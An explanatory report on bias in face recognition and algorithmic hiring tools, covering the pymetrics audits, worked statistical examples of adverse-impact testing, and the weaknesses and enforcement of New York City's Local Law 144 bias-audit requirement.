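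The type of photo matters at least as much. The Federation found that the best algorithm for matching police mugshots missed about 1 match in 500 on mugshots but about 1 in 30 when comparing kiosk photos with visa photos. Even a kiosk photo is usually better than a ceiling camera's frame of someone walking past in a hat. Grother (2026), who works on the tests at NIST, showed in a June talk, *Face Recognition*, that very low-resolution images can cause false matches and that turning the face away from the camera can increase both false matches and missed matches.

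NIST says that poor photos may widen or narrow the gap in false matches between groups, depending on the algorithm. A large gap on good portraits is therefore a warning sign, but a small one does not guarantee similar results in a shop, which will also have its own watchlist, threshold and mix of customers. NIST advises buyers to consider outside tests before deployment, run large batches of searches through the actual system, and set the threshold for whichever group has the most false matches.

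### What 18 hiring vendors meant by "de-biased"

Hiring tools have no equivalent of NIST's public rankings, so buyers depend more on what vendors choose to publish. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues examined the public claims of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments for job candidates, such as questionnaires, games and recorded video interviews. Many vendors mentioned bias, but few explained in detail how they checked that their assessments worked or reduced unequal results.

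Vendors that did explain "de-biasing" usually meant something narrow by it. They compared selection rates between groups, often using the four-fifths rule. If the gap was too large, they removed some of the information that contributed to it, retrained the model and checked again. The game-based assessment company pymetrics was among those that described such a process.

Suppose a model advances 30% of men and 21% of women, an impact ratio of 0.70. After the vendor removes a few inputs and retrains it, the model advances 30% of men and 25% of women. The ratio is now 0.83, so the vendor calls the model de-biased. This is an improvement, but women still advance less often, and the ratio could fall below 0.8 again with a different employer's applicants.

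The study records what vendors said in public before the current generation of language models. It could not show what they told customers privately or whether their tools worked. Its distinction between claiming to reduce bias and explaining how is still useful for evaluating a vendor's marketing material.

### Turning the claim into one a buyer can test

A buyer can start by asking the vendor to replace "unbiased" with figures that someone could check, though they could still be false. For a hiring tool, the vendor might write, "In March 2026, version 4.2 advanced 31% of 2,400 men and 29% of 2,100 women who applied for warehouse jobs at three US employers." For face recognition in shops, the vendor should give the false alert rate for each group, along with the threshold, the size of the watchlist and the kind of camera.

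The records that the FTC demanded from IntelliVision are a good guide to what a buyer should request from a vendor, especially the test results that count against the vendor's claim. If a vendor ran five tests and advertises the best result, it should provide the other four. The buyer should also ask who did the testing, who paid for it, and whether the product has changed since.

Sample size also matters. By the same 3 ÷ *n* estimate used for the ElevenLabs tests, a tester needs about 3,000 error-free searches of people in a group to put that group's false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. A vendor that tested 200 Black women and found no errors has shown only that their rate is probably below 1.5%. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 Black women as customers could still have up to 150 false alerts.

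The buyer then needs to test the system on its own applicants or cameras, with staff recording the outcome of every decision or alert. Rite Aid's second system had a button for reporting bad matches, but the company did not require employees to use it. The buyer can also ask the vendor to put the numerical claim in the contract, with a duty to retest after each update. If the brochure promises zero bias but the contract disclaims all responsibility for accuracy, the buyer should give more weight to the contract.

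## A vendor's fairness promise tested twice: pymetrics

pymetrics, a game-based assessment company founded in 2013, is one of the few hiring-tool vendors whose product has had two publicly available outside examinations. The company promised employers that every model it put into use met the four-fifths rule. Academics with access to its code audited that promise in 2020 and concluded that pymetrics passed. Another group later obtained the models' recommendations for millions of real applicants. In 2026 they reported adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the jobs they could assess.

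### Games, models and a promise

An applicant plays 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. Nobody wins or loses, and the company assesses only how the applicant plays.

pymetrics usually builds a separate model for each job. At least 50 of the employer's successful staff in that job play the games, and the company trains the model to tell their play apart from that of other people in its database. An applicant who plays like the successful staff gets a high score. In the usual set-up, the model recommends applicants who score above the 50th percentile and highly recommends those above the 70th. Employers typically reject the rest.

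If most of the successful staff used to train a model are white men, it may favour habits of play that are more common among white men, whether or not those habits help anyone do the job. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* how pymetrics tried to prevent this. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and race, with equal proportions from each group. If any group's impact ratio was below 0.8 at either cut-off, pymetrics tried other combinations of game measurements. If it could not find a model that was both accurate enough and fair by this measure, it did not release one.

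In *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper for employers, pymetrics wrote that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms". It promised "frequent checks" on real applicants after release and said that Northeastern University had audited its platform for fairness.

### Inside the 2020 audit

Four computer scientists from Northeastern carried out the audit in the summer of 2020. They called it a "cooperative audit" because they were outsiders working with the company's consent and with access to its code. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues set out the results in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The academics wrote that report on their own, but four pymetrics employees co-wrote the later conference paper.

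pymetrics gave the auditors internal manuals, source code and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with notes and results. One was the blank template that the company's data scientists start from. Six came from recent work for clients. pymetrics picked five of these at random and added another because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness tests. The last notebook came with the full data behind a finished model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They also watched a data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the company really worked as the files suggested. They did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run.

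The auditors asked five questions. Did the code calculate the impact ratio correctly? Did the models use race or sex as an input? Could someone trick the software into passing a biased model? Did the company have safeguards against careless or dishonest staff? Did the way it prepared its data hide any bias?

The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to seven groups (men, women and five racial or ethnic categories), and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs.

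The auditors tried to trick the software as a client who wanted a biased tool might. Such a client might choose only white men as its successful staff, or have one employee play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 people. The auditors fed in made-up staff data, some of it weighted heavily towards white men. In every test, the software either produced a model that met the four-fifths rule despite the skewed data, or could not produce one that met the rule and so had none to release.

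A data scientist could still have skipped the tests, because nothing in the software prevented the release of an untested model. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection, since two people would have to collude to release a biased model on purpose.

The question about data preparation concerned missing results. Some players skip a game or lose their connection, and pymetrics filled these gaps with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, so more of their results were filled in this way. The auditors filled the gaps in the test data by other methods and recalculated the ratios. The model still met the four-fifths rule, even with a cut-off as strict as the 80th percentile.

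The auditors said they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to its limits.

pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university, and all the money arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. The contract, budget and work plan are available from Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits*. The auditors were free to publish unfavourable results, although they had to give the company 30 days to fix a problem before discussing it in public. The lead auditor also agreed not to work for a competitor. These terms could not remove every pressure that comes with a client's money, but pymetrics could not withhold the fee over a bad result, and anyone can read what the two sides agreed.

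### What the auditors did not examine

The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule as a measure of fairness, or the racial and gender categories that pymetrics used. They also agreed not to test combinations of these categories, such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists.

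The audit's conclusion covered only the standard process, but pymetrics sometimes customised models for clients. According to Wilson and colleagues, customisation could include replacing the four-fifths rule with a different measure of fairness. An employer therefore could not assume that the audit applied to a customised model.

The auditors did not examine how pymetrics checked models already in use, the exclusion that mattered most for later events. pymetrics said that it checked these models against real applicants every year and replaced any that failed.

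The auditors did have doubts about the bias group, because they could not tell how closely its members resembled the applicants for any particular job. The members were past players who had chosen to report their race and sex. Equal proportions give each demographic group enough people for a stable estimate, but the Black players in the sample may still differ from the Black applicants for a trainee banker's job in education, experience or habits of play.

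pymetrics supplied some reassuring figures. Its players came from 191 countries, for example, and it had built models for a wide range of occupations. Wilson and colleagues also thought their concerns were valid "only up to a point", because the yearly checks should catch any model that failed with real applicants. That was sensible as a description of how the system ought to work. It also meant that their answer to a serious doubt about the pre-release test relied on a safeguard they had not audited.

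A buyer who saw only the white paper would have learned none of this. It mentioned the audit in one sentence, next to a claim that pymetrics complied with the four-fifths rule "to ensure equal employment for all gender and ethnic groups".

### Four million real applications

pymetrics' own researchers also studied real applicants. They took 60 models that the company had built for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020, and compared Black with white applicants for 52 of them. The average impact ratio was 0.93, well above the 0.8 threshold.

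Even with a healthy average, the models for some jobs could have had problems. The ratios varied between models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, then as a rough estimate, one model in ten would have fallen below 0.8.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger set of results. pymetrics gave them data on 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, the company had 30 days to review the paper and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto their findings.

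Across all applications from people who reported their race, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore:

52.5 ÷ 58.3 ≈ 0.90

On these pooled figures pymetrics passes comfortably, as it did in its own analysis.

But people screened by pymetrics are applying for a particular job with a particular employer, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that the federal guidelines call for an assessment of each job. They also point out that New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to let auditors merge data from several employers.

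Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for general readers, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain the difference. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.4 |
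| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled result shows no disparity, but a Black applicant for the finance job is much less likely to pass than a white one. White applicants for the warehouse job could complain too, since their ratio is 50 ÷ 70, or about 0.71.

### Separating real gaps from chance

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They used a *z*-test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the amount of variation one would expect from chance:

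z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most successful group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A result of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the finance job, the model recommends 80 of 200 people, so p is 0.4:

z = (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ √[0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 2.9

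The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. With ten applicants in each group instead of 100, the same selection rates would give a *z* of only about 0.9.

Testing hundreds of positions can also produce many false alarms. If there were no real gaps and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 772 tests would produce about 39 on average. The requirement for a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of these, but not all.

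The researchers handled this with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed arising by chance. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a higher limit for each successive rank. With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 (0.05 ÷ 772) for the smallest p-value and 100 times that for the hundredth. The method accepts the last result in the ranking whose p-value meets its limit, along with every result ranked before it. This should keep false alarms to no more than about 5% of the accepted results on average.

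Before the correction, 136 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants (17.6%) showed adverse impact against them. After it, 82 positions (10.62%) did. The corrected figure is a better estimate of how common the problem was. But an individual employer might still want to investigate a position that the correction removed from the count, because a regulator could examine that position on its own.

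The corrected results for the four groups were:

| Group | Positions with enough data | Positions showing adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The 82 positions attracted 39,986 applications from Black people, about 490 each. These positions made up a larger share of applications than of positions because many people applied for them. A gap of a given size is also more likely to be statistically significant in a popular job, because the sample is larger.

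Stanford HAI reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to an affected position, but in the paper 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to affected positions. The share of applicants was 30.70%. The 10.62% figure covers only the 772 positions that the researchers could assess for Black applicants, not all 1,746.

If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

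The researchers also tested combinations of race and sex, which the 2020 auditors had agreed to leave out. About 8% of the positions they could assess showed adverse impact against Black women, but those positions received almost 44% of Black women's applications. Fewer than 2% of positions showed adverse impact against women as a whole. An audit that tested sex and race separately could have missed much of the adverse impact against Black women.

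The pooled result probably passed mainly because the many positions with small gaps diluted the smaller number with large ones. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, as in the warehouse and finance example, but this probably mattered less because very few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Suppose ten jobs each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. The model recommends 60 white applicants for every job, but 57 Black applicants for each of nine jobs and 36 for the tenth. The tenth job has a ratio of 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 549 ÷ 600, or about 0.92.

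Sorting the positions into broad occupational groups revealed little more. The combined ratio stayed above 0.8 in nearly every group, though in architecture and engineering it fell below 0.8 for both Black and Asian applicants. To assess its own vacancies, an employer needs figures for those specific positions.

### The limits of the 2026 study

About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues think this led them to underestimate the problem, because they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race and could not count everyone who applied to the others. They probably did underestimate the total number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race tend to play the games differently from those who do not.

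The study also applies an American standard to applicants from around the world. Only 16% said they lived in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. A ratio below 0.8 is informative in any country, but US employment law will not cover many of these applications.

The researchers had no measure of how well applicants could do the jobs or how accurately the models predicted performance, so they could not tell whether an employer could justify a gap as job-related, or whether an equally good model with a smaller gap was available. Both questions matter in a discrimination case. The study does not find that pymetrics or any employer broke the law.

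They also did not know how employers used the recommendations. They treated "not recommended" as a rejection. This is reasonable when a job attracts thousands of applicants, but some clients divided the scores into three or five bands and may have considered applicants further down the list.

Stanford HAI's summary overstates the study when it says the study shows that AI hiring tools "increase racial bias". To show an increase, the researchers would have needed to know how the same employers would have chosen without the tool. In its white paper, pymetrics argued that the usual alternatives were worse, claiming that selection by résumé advances 74 applicants of colour for every 100 white applicants and that cognitive tests advance only 32. Those are a vendor's figures for its competitors, but an employer that drops a flawed tool needs to know what will replace it.

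Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### The same people, rejected again

When many employers use one vendor, a person who does badly with one of them may do badly with all of them. pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who applied to a second employer within that time was assessed on the same results. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so an applicant to two employers that shared a model could receive the same score from both.

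Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation for any of them. On average, the models turned down 41.8% of applications. If every decision had been independent and carried that same risk, the proportion would have been about 3%:

0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 ≈ 0.03

The researchers then made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and still found more people rejected for every position they applied to than independent decisions would produce. Among the only 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or about 21, got no recommendation at all. About 84% of applicants applied to just one position.

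Part of this pattern could be harmless, because a person who lacks the skills for a certain kind of work should expect several rejections, even from employers who judge independently and well. As a baseline, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce.

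The comparison is useful but not decisive, because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so one would expect more repeated rejections among them, whoever was judging.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through models for jobs they had never applied for. The final sample contained 939 people and 495 models. Every person received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated people applying to a realistic range of jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

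An employer could not discover this problem by auditing its own hiring, because its records show whom it rejected but not what happened to those people elsewhere. The vendor holds the records for all its clients, so it is much better able to check for the problem.

### How both studies can be right

The auditors checked whether pymetrics had a working pre-release test for bias, while Bommasani and colleagues measured the outcomes for real applicants. A company can carry out such a test faithfully and still release models that show adverse impact in use.

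Neither study establishes why this happened, but the applicants for some jobs may have differed from the bias group. For example, a model might recommend 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.9. If a bank then attracts white applicants whose style of play scores unusually well, the same model might recommend 60% of them and still 45% of the Black applicants. The ratio would fall to 0.75 without any change to the model or mistake in the code.

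Customised models might explain some of the failures. Changes to the process might too, since the data begin well before the audit and continue for more than two years after it. The auditors also had complete data for only one finished model, while pymetrics told them it had more than 600 active client projects in 2020.

The yearly checks may also have been too slow or too limited. A model that failed in its first month could have screened applicants for most of a year before anyone noticed, and the 2026 study would include those applicants even if pymetrics later replaced the model. The company's written procedure also left out any group that made up less than 2% of the applicants for a position. Choosing between these explanations would require the pre-release test results for the 82 positions and records of any later checks and replacements.

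Lichtenberg writes that the vendor had been "asking the wrong question" by pooling its results. That is a fair criticism of the analysis it published, but pymetrics knew to check each position and location separately. The internal guide that Wilson and colleagues quote told staff to select the data for one position and location, calculate the impact ratios, test them for significance, and repeat this for every other position and location. If staff did this with real applicants, they should have found at least some of the gaps. An employer considering such a tool can ask to see the results for jobs like its own.

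Testing each position separately can miss a real gap when there are few applicants. Suppose a model recommends 50% of white applicants and 37.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. That gap becomes statistically significant only with about 121 applicants from each group. An employer with 40 Black applicants might find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that there is no gap. To get a larger sample, it could combine several years of applications for the same job, or group very similar jobs, as long as it also looks at the separate figures.

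### When four-fifths becomes the target

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, criticise the practice, which pymetrics shared with other vendors, of building models to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies devised the rule to decide which past hiring decisions to examine more closely. US courts have generally declined to treat it as the legal test for adverse impact, and often rely on tests of statistical significance instead. A vendor that aims for a ratio of 0.8 may therefore still leave its clients open to a lawsuit.

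Raghavan and Kim stress that a model can pass the rule only on a particular set of data, so a vendor that promises compliance before release is predicting who will apply. If the vendor accepts a model with a ratio of 0.81 on its test sample, a small error in that prediction could put the ratio among actual applicants below 0.8.

Vendors could also abuse the choice of data. A vendor whose model recommends too few Black applicants could add some highly qualified Black people to the test sample, which would raise the ratio without helping real applicants. The auditors did not report any such additions at pymetrics, which said that it drew its bias groups more or less at random from a large pool. But a buyer who sees only the final ratio cannot tell whether the vendor chose the sample to raise it.

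The rule also does not measure whether a tool chooses well. A tool that picked people by tossing a coin would have roughly equal selection rates but would be useless. More worryingly, a tool might work for one group and not for another. Suppose that 50 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants could do a job well. The tool recommends 50 people from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. It finds 45 of the capable white applicants, but it chooses among Black applicants at random and finds only about 25 of the capable ones, so the other half lose their chance. The employer may also conclude that Black recruits perform worse, when the real problem is that the tool cannot identify capable Black applicants.

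Still, Raghavan and Kim see some value in comparing selection rates. The comparison does not rely on past performance reviews, which may be biased. It can also push developers to look for alternatives, because equally accurate models can have very different gaps between groups. In its documentation, pymetrics told its data scientists to choose the less biased model in such cases.

Raghavan and Kim would keep the comparison and have developers report three more things before release: how accurately the model predicts its intended outcome, whether it is equally accurate for each group, and whether people with the same score go on to do equally well regardless of group. They argue that even then, passing an audit should not protect a company from later discrimination claims, because legal immunity would give it a reason to manipulate the audit.

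All three checks require evidence about how people perform in the job. pymetrics showed the Northeastern auditors a confidential presentation with results from studies of whether its games worked, and the auditors urged the company to publish those results.

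## When the law requires a bias audit: New York City's Local Law 144

pymetrics volunteered for its 2020 audit. In New York City, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants has no such choice. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which requires an independent bias audit of the tool every year and publication of the main figures. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

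Under Local Law 144, an employer must commission a set of calculations about its hiring software and publish them, but it can keep using the software whatever the results. Some early news reports suggested a much more demanding rule, that companies would have to prove the software "isn't sexist or racist", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues recount in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

### Which tools the law covers

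The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a tool is covered if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law covers screening as well as the final decision. It does not cover searching a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because they have not yet applied for a specific job.

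Whether the law covers a tool depends largely on the word "substantially". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the test in the city's rules. A tool meets the test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35% and a work sample 25%. The law covers the tool because its score outweighs every other criterion. A second employer gives the same tool's score 40%, the interview 40% and the work sample 20%. Because the score only ties with the interview, the second employer appears to need no audit, although the software affects its applicants just as much.

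Employers make this judgment themselves. Wright and colleagues point out that the law provides no formal way to challenge it.

### What the employer must publish

DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. An auditor must exercise objective and impartial judgment and cannot have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. A vendor can commission an audit of its own tool and give it to customers, but each employer remains responsible for ensuring that a valid audit exists.

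For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. Including the combinations is a strength, since the 2020 pymetrics audit left them out and the later study found many of the problems among these combined groups. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate.

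The employer must publish these rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each category, and the number whose category is unknown. It must also give the date of the audit, the date it began using the tool, and the source of the data. The calculations do not cover age, disability, or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues report that Groves and colleagues, who analysed public comments on the draft rules, attributed that omission partly to industry lobbying.

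Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using such a tool. A candidate can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, as disability law sometimes does.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.4 for Black applicants can publish the figure and still comply fully. DCWP notes that federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. New York State's law matters more now that the federal government opposes liability for unequal effects. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* discusses a recent amendment under which an employer may have to show that a practice with unequal effects is job-related and that a less discriminatory one would not work. A low published ratio could help a plaintiff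 start such a case.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day. But they note that the law does not define whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so the real exposure is unclear. Applicants themselves cannot sue under Local Law 144.

### Whose records the auditor can use

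The auditor should normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on real candidates. These can come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on pooled records if it has contributed its own or is using the tool for the first time.

Pooling makes sense for an employer with few applicants, but it can hide that employer's results, just as pymetrics' overall figures hid the gaps in particular jobs. An employer whose own ratio is 0.5 could contribute 200 records to a pool of 100,000 and post the pool's ratio of 0.96.

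The auditor can also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a sample of 500 people, such a category has fewer than ten, too few for a reliable rate. But in a pool of a million, it could have 19,000, which is more than enough to measure.

If the historical data are too sparse for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. DCWP has set no threshold for significance, so the auditor decides when this exception applies. It has also set no requirements for the test data, beyond telling employers to explain why they used it and where it came from. An employer that never asks applicants for their race or sex may therefore be able to post an audit of people who never applied to it. The pre-release tests that pymetrics ran on past players had the same weakness.

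Employers can also restrict historical data by region or period, although the summary should explain why. An employer with a ratio of 0.74 one year and 0.85 the next has a reason to use only the second year's data. Gerchick and colleagues cite researchers' worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most flattering result.

### What 116 published audits contained

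Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city has no public collection of the audits and employers posted them in different places. Some employers and auditors replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly, so they had to leave it out.

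They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software. The gap suggests that some companies broke the law, but it doesn't show how many, because a company can use such software merely to store applications, and some of the 500 may not be hiring in New York.

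The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination, but the researchers published their data and code so that others can check the analysis. They conclude that the audits do not adequately evaluate potential bias. Their reasons include opaque pooling of data, questionable uses of test data, missing demographic information, and measures that do not match how employers use the tools. Most of the published results, taken at face value, do not suggest a breach of the four-fifths rule, but the researchers show that many tools could breach it once applicants whose race or sex is unknown are taken into account.

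To see how, suppose an employer has these records:

| Race on record | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| White | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| None | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The auditor ignores the last row and reports an impact ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. But those 100 people do have a race, and the employer does not know it. In the worst case for Black applicants, all 40 who passed were white and all 60 who failed were Black. The rates would then be:

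Black: 90 ÷ 260 ≈ 0.346

White: 140 ÷ 240 ≈ 0.583

Impact ratio: 0.346 ÷ 0.583 ≈ 0.59

At the opposite extreme, if all 40 who passed were Black and all 60 who failed were white, the selection rates would be 54% for Black applicants and 38% for white applicants, a ratio of about 0.71 for white applicants. The published 0.90 is compatible with a serious gap in either direction.

Neither extreme is likely. Suppose instead that the unrecorded group contains 50 Black and 50 white applicants. To bring the overall ratio for Black applicants below 0.8, no more than 12 of the 50 Black applicants (24%) could have passed, compared with 28 of the 50 white applicants (56%). That gap is far wider than the one among applicants whose race is known. With a fifth of the data missing, the audit would be wrong about the four-fifths rule only if the missing applicants had fared quite differently from the rest.

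The audit's result becomes much easier to overturn as the unrecorded group grows. If that group contained 200 Black and 200 white applicants, with the same overall pass rate of 40%, it would be enough for 65 of the Black applicants (32.5%) and 95 of the white applicants (47.5%) to have passed. An unrecorded group this large is realistic, since about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no race on record.

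DCWP forbids auditors to guess people's missing race or sex data, for instance with software that infers it from names. This rule avoids one source of error but leaves applicants with missing data out of the ratios. The required figures include the number of people in the unknown category, but not how many of them passed. An employer that relies on a vendor's audit when buying a tool should ask for both numbers and repeat the calculation above.

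The median measure for scoring tools can mislead even when every record is complete. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and five women, the selection rate is 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of about 0.33. For an employer that rejects only the lowest scorers, the median could instead exaggerate a gap. An employer should ask for the ratio at the cut-off it will use.

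### Employers that post nothing

Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers were complying. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use an automated tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool because people have enough influence over the decisions. It may be waiting for an auditor. It may have posted the report somewhere the students did not look, or sent its notices by email. It may also have broken the law by withholding an audit it considered too risky to publish, but outsiders cannot distinguish this from having no tool. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this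 situation, in which researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law.

The law also gives employers a reason not to publish an audit. A published audit with a poor ratio may lead to a discrimination claim, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish. The fine for not publishing is capped, and a lawsuit could cost far more. An employer that expects a bad result may well prefer not to commission an audit, particularly if it thinks the city will never ask for one.

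This makes the published results hard to interpret. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports that Wright's team collected contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% were above 0.8. But suppose 100 employers had their tools audited, and 80 got good results. If half of those 80 published their results, and only two of the other 20 did, the public would see 42 audits, and 40 of them (95%) would look good, although the true share was 80%. Nobody knows how strong this effect is in New York, but the employers' discretion makes some effect likely.

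Gerchick and colleagues also report that auditors working under the law told Groves and her colleagues they had trouble getting the data they needed. The auditors worried, too, that the law's loose wording would let bad actors cherry-pick or comply in letter only. Getting data is a particular problem because the law puts its duties on employers, while the vendor usually has the training data and access to the tool's inner workings. An auditor can calculate selection rates without these, but would struggle to explain why a gap in the rates exists or how to close it.

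### How the city has enforced the law

DCWP never seemed eager to take on this work. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told a City Council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach" and said there had been few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

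The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a critical review of this approach in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, when DCWP received only two complaints about automated hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

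Even a working phone line might not have produced many complaints. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and details of any notice they received. If an employer illegally gave no notice, an applicant is unlikely to know that a tool exists, let alone its name.

The Comptroller also checked DCWP's review of published audits. DCWP had looked at 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, write that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has ruled on whether they were violations. DCWP had taken the 32 names from Cornell and ACLU research on companies that had already published audits, so its review could not have found an employer that needed an audit and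 had posted nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, get technical help from the city's technology office, and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It would not commit to looking for violations before receiving a complaint, investigating why complaints were so rare, or fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

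Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have investigated proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the agency's refusal to look for violations was a choice about resources, which new leadership could reverse.

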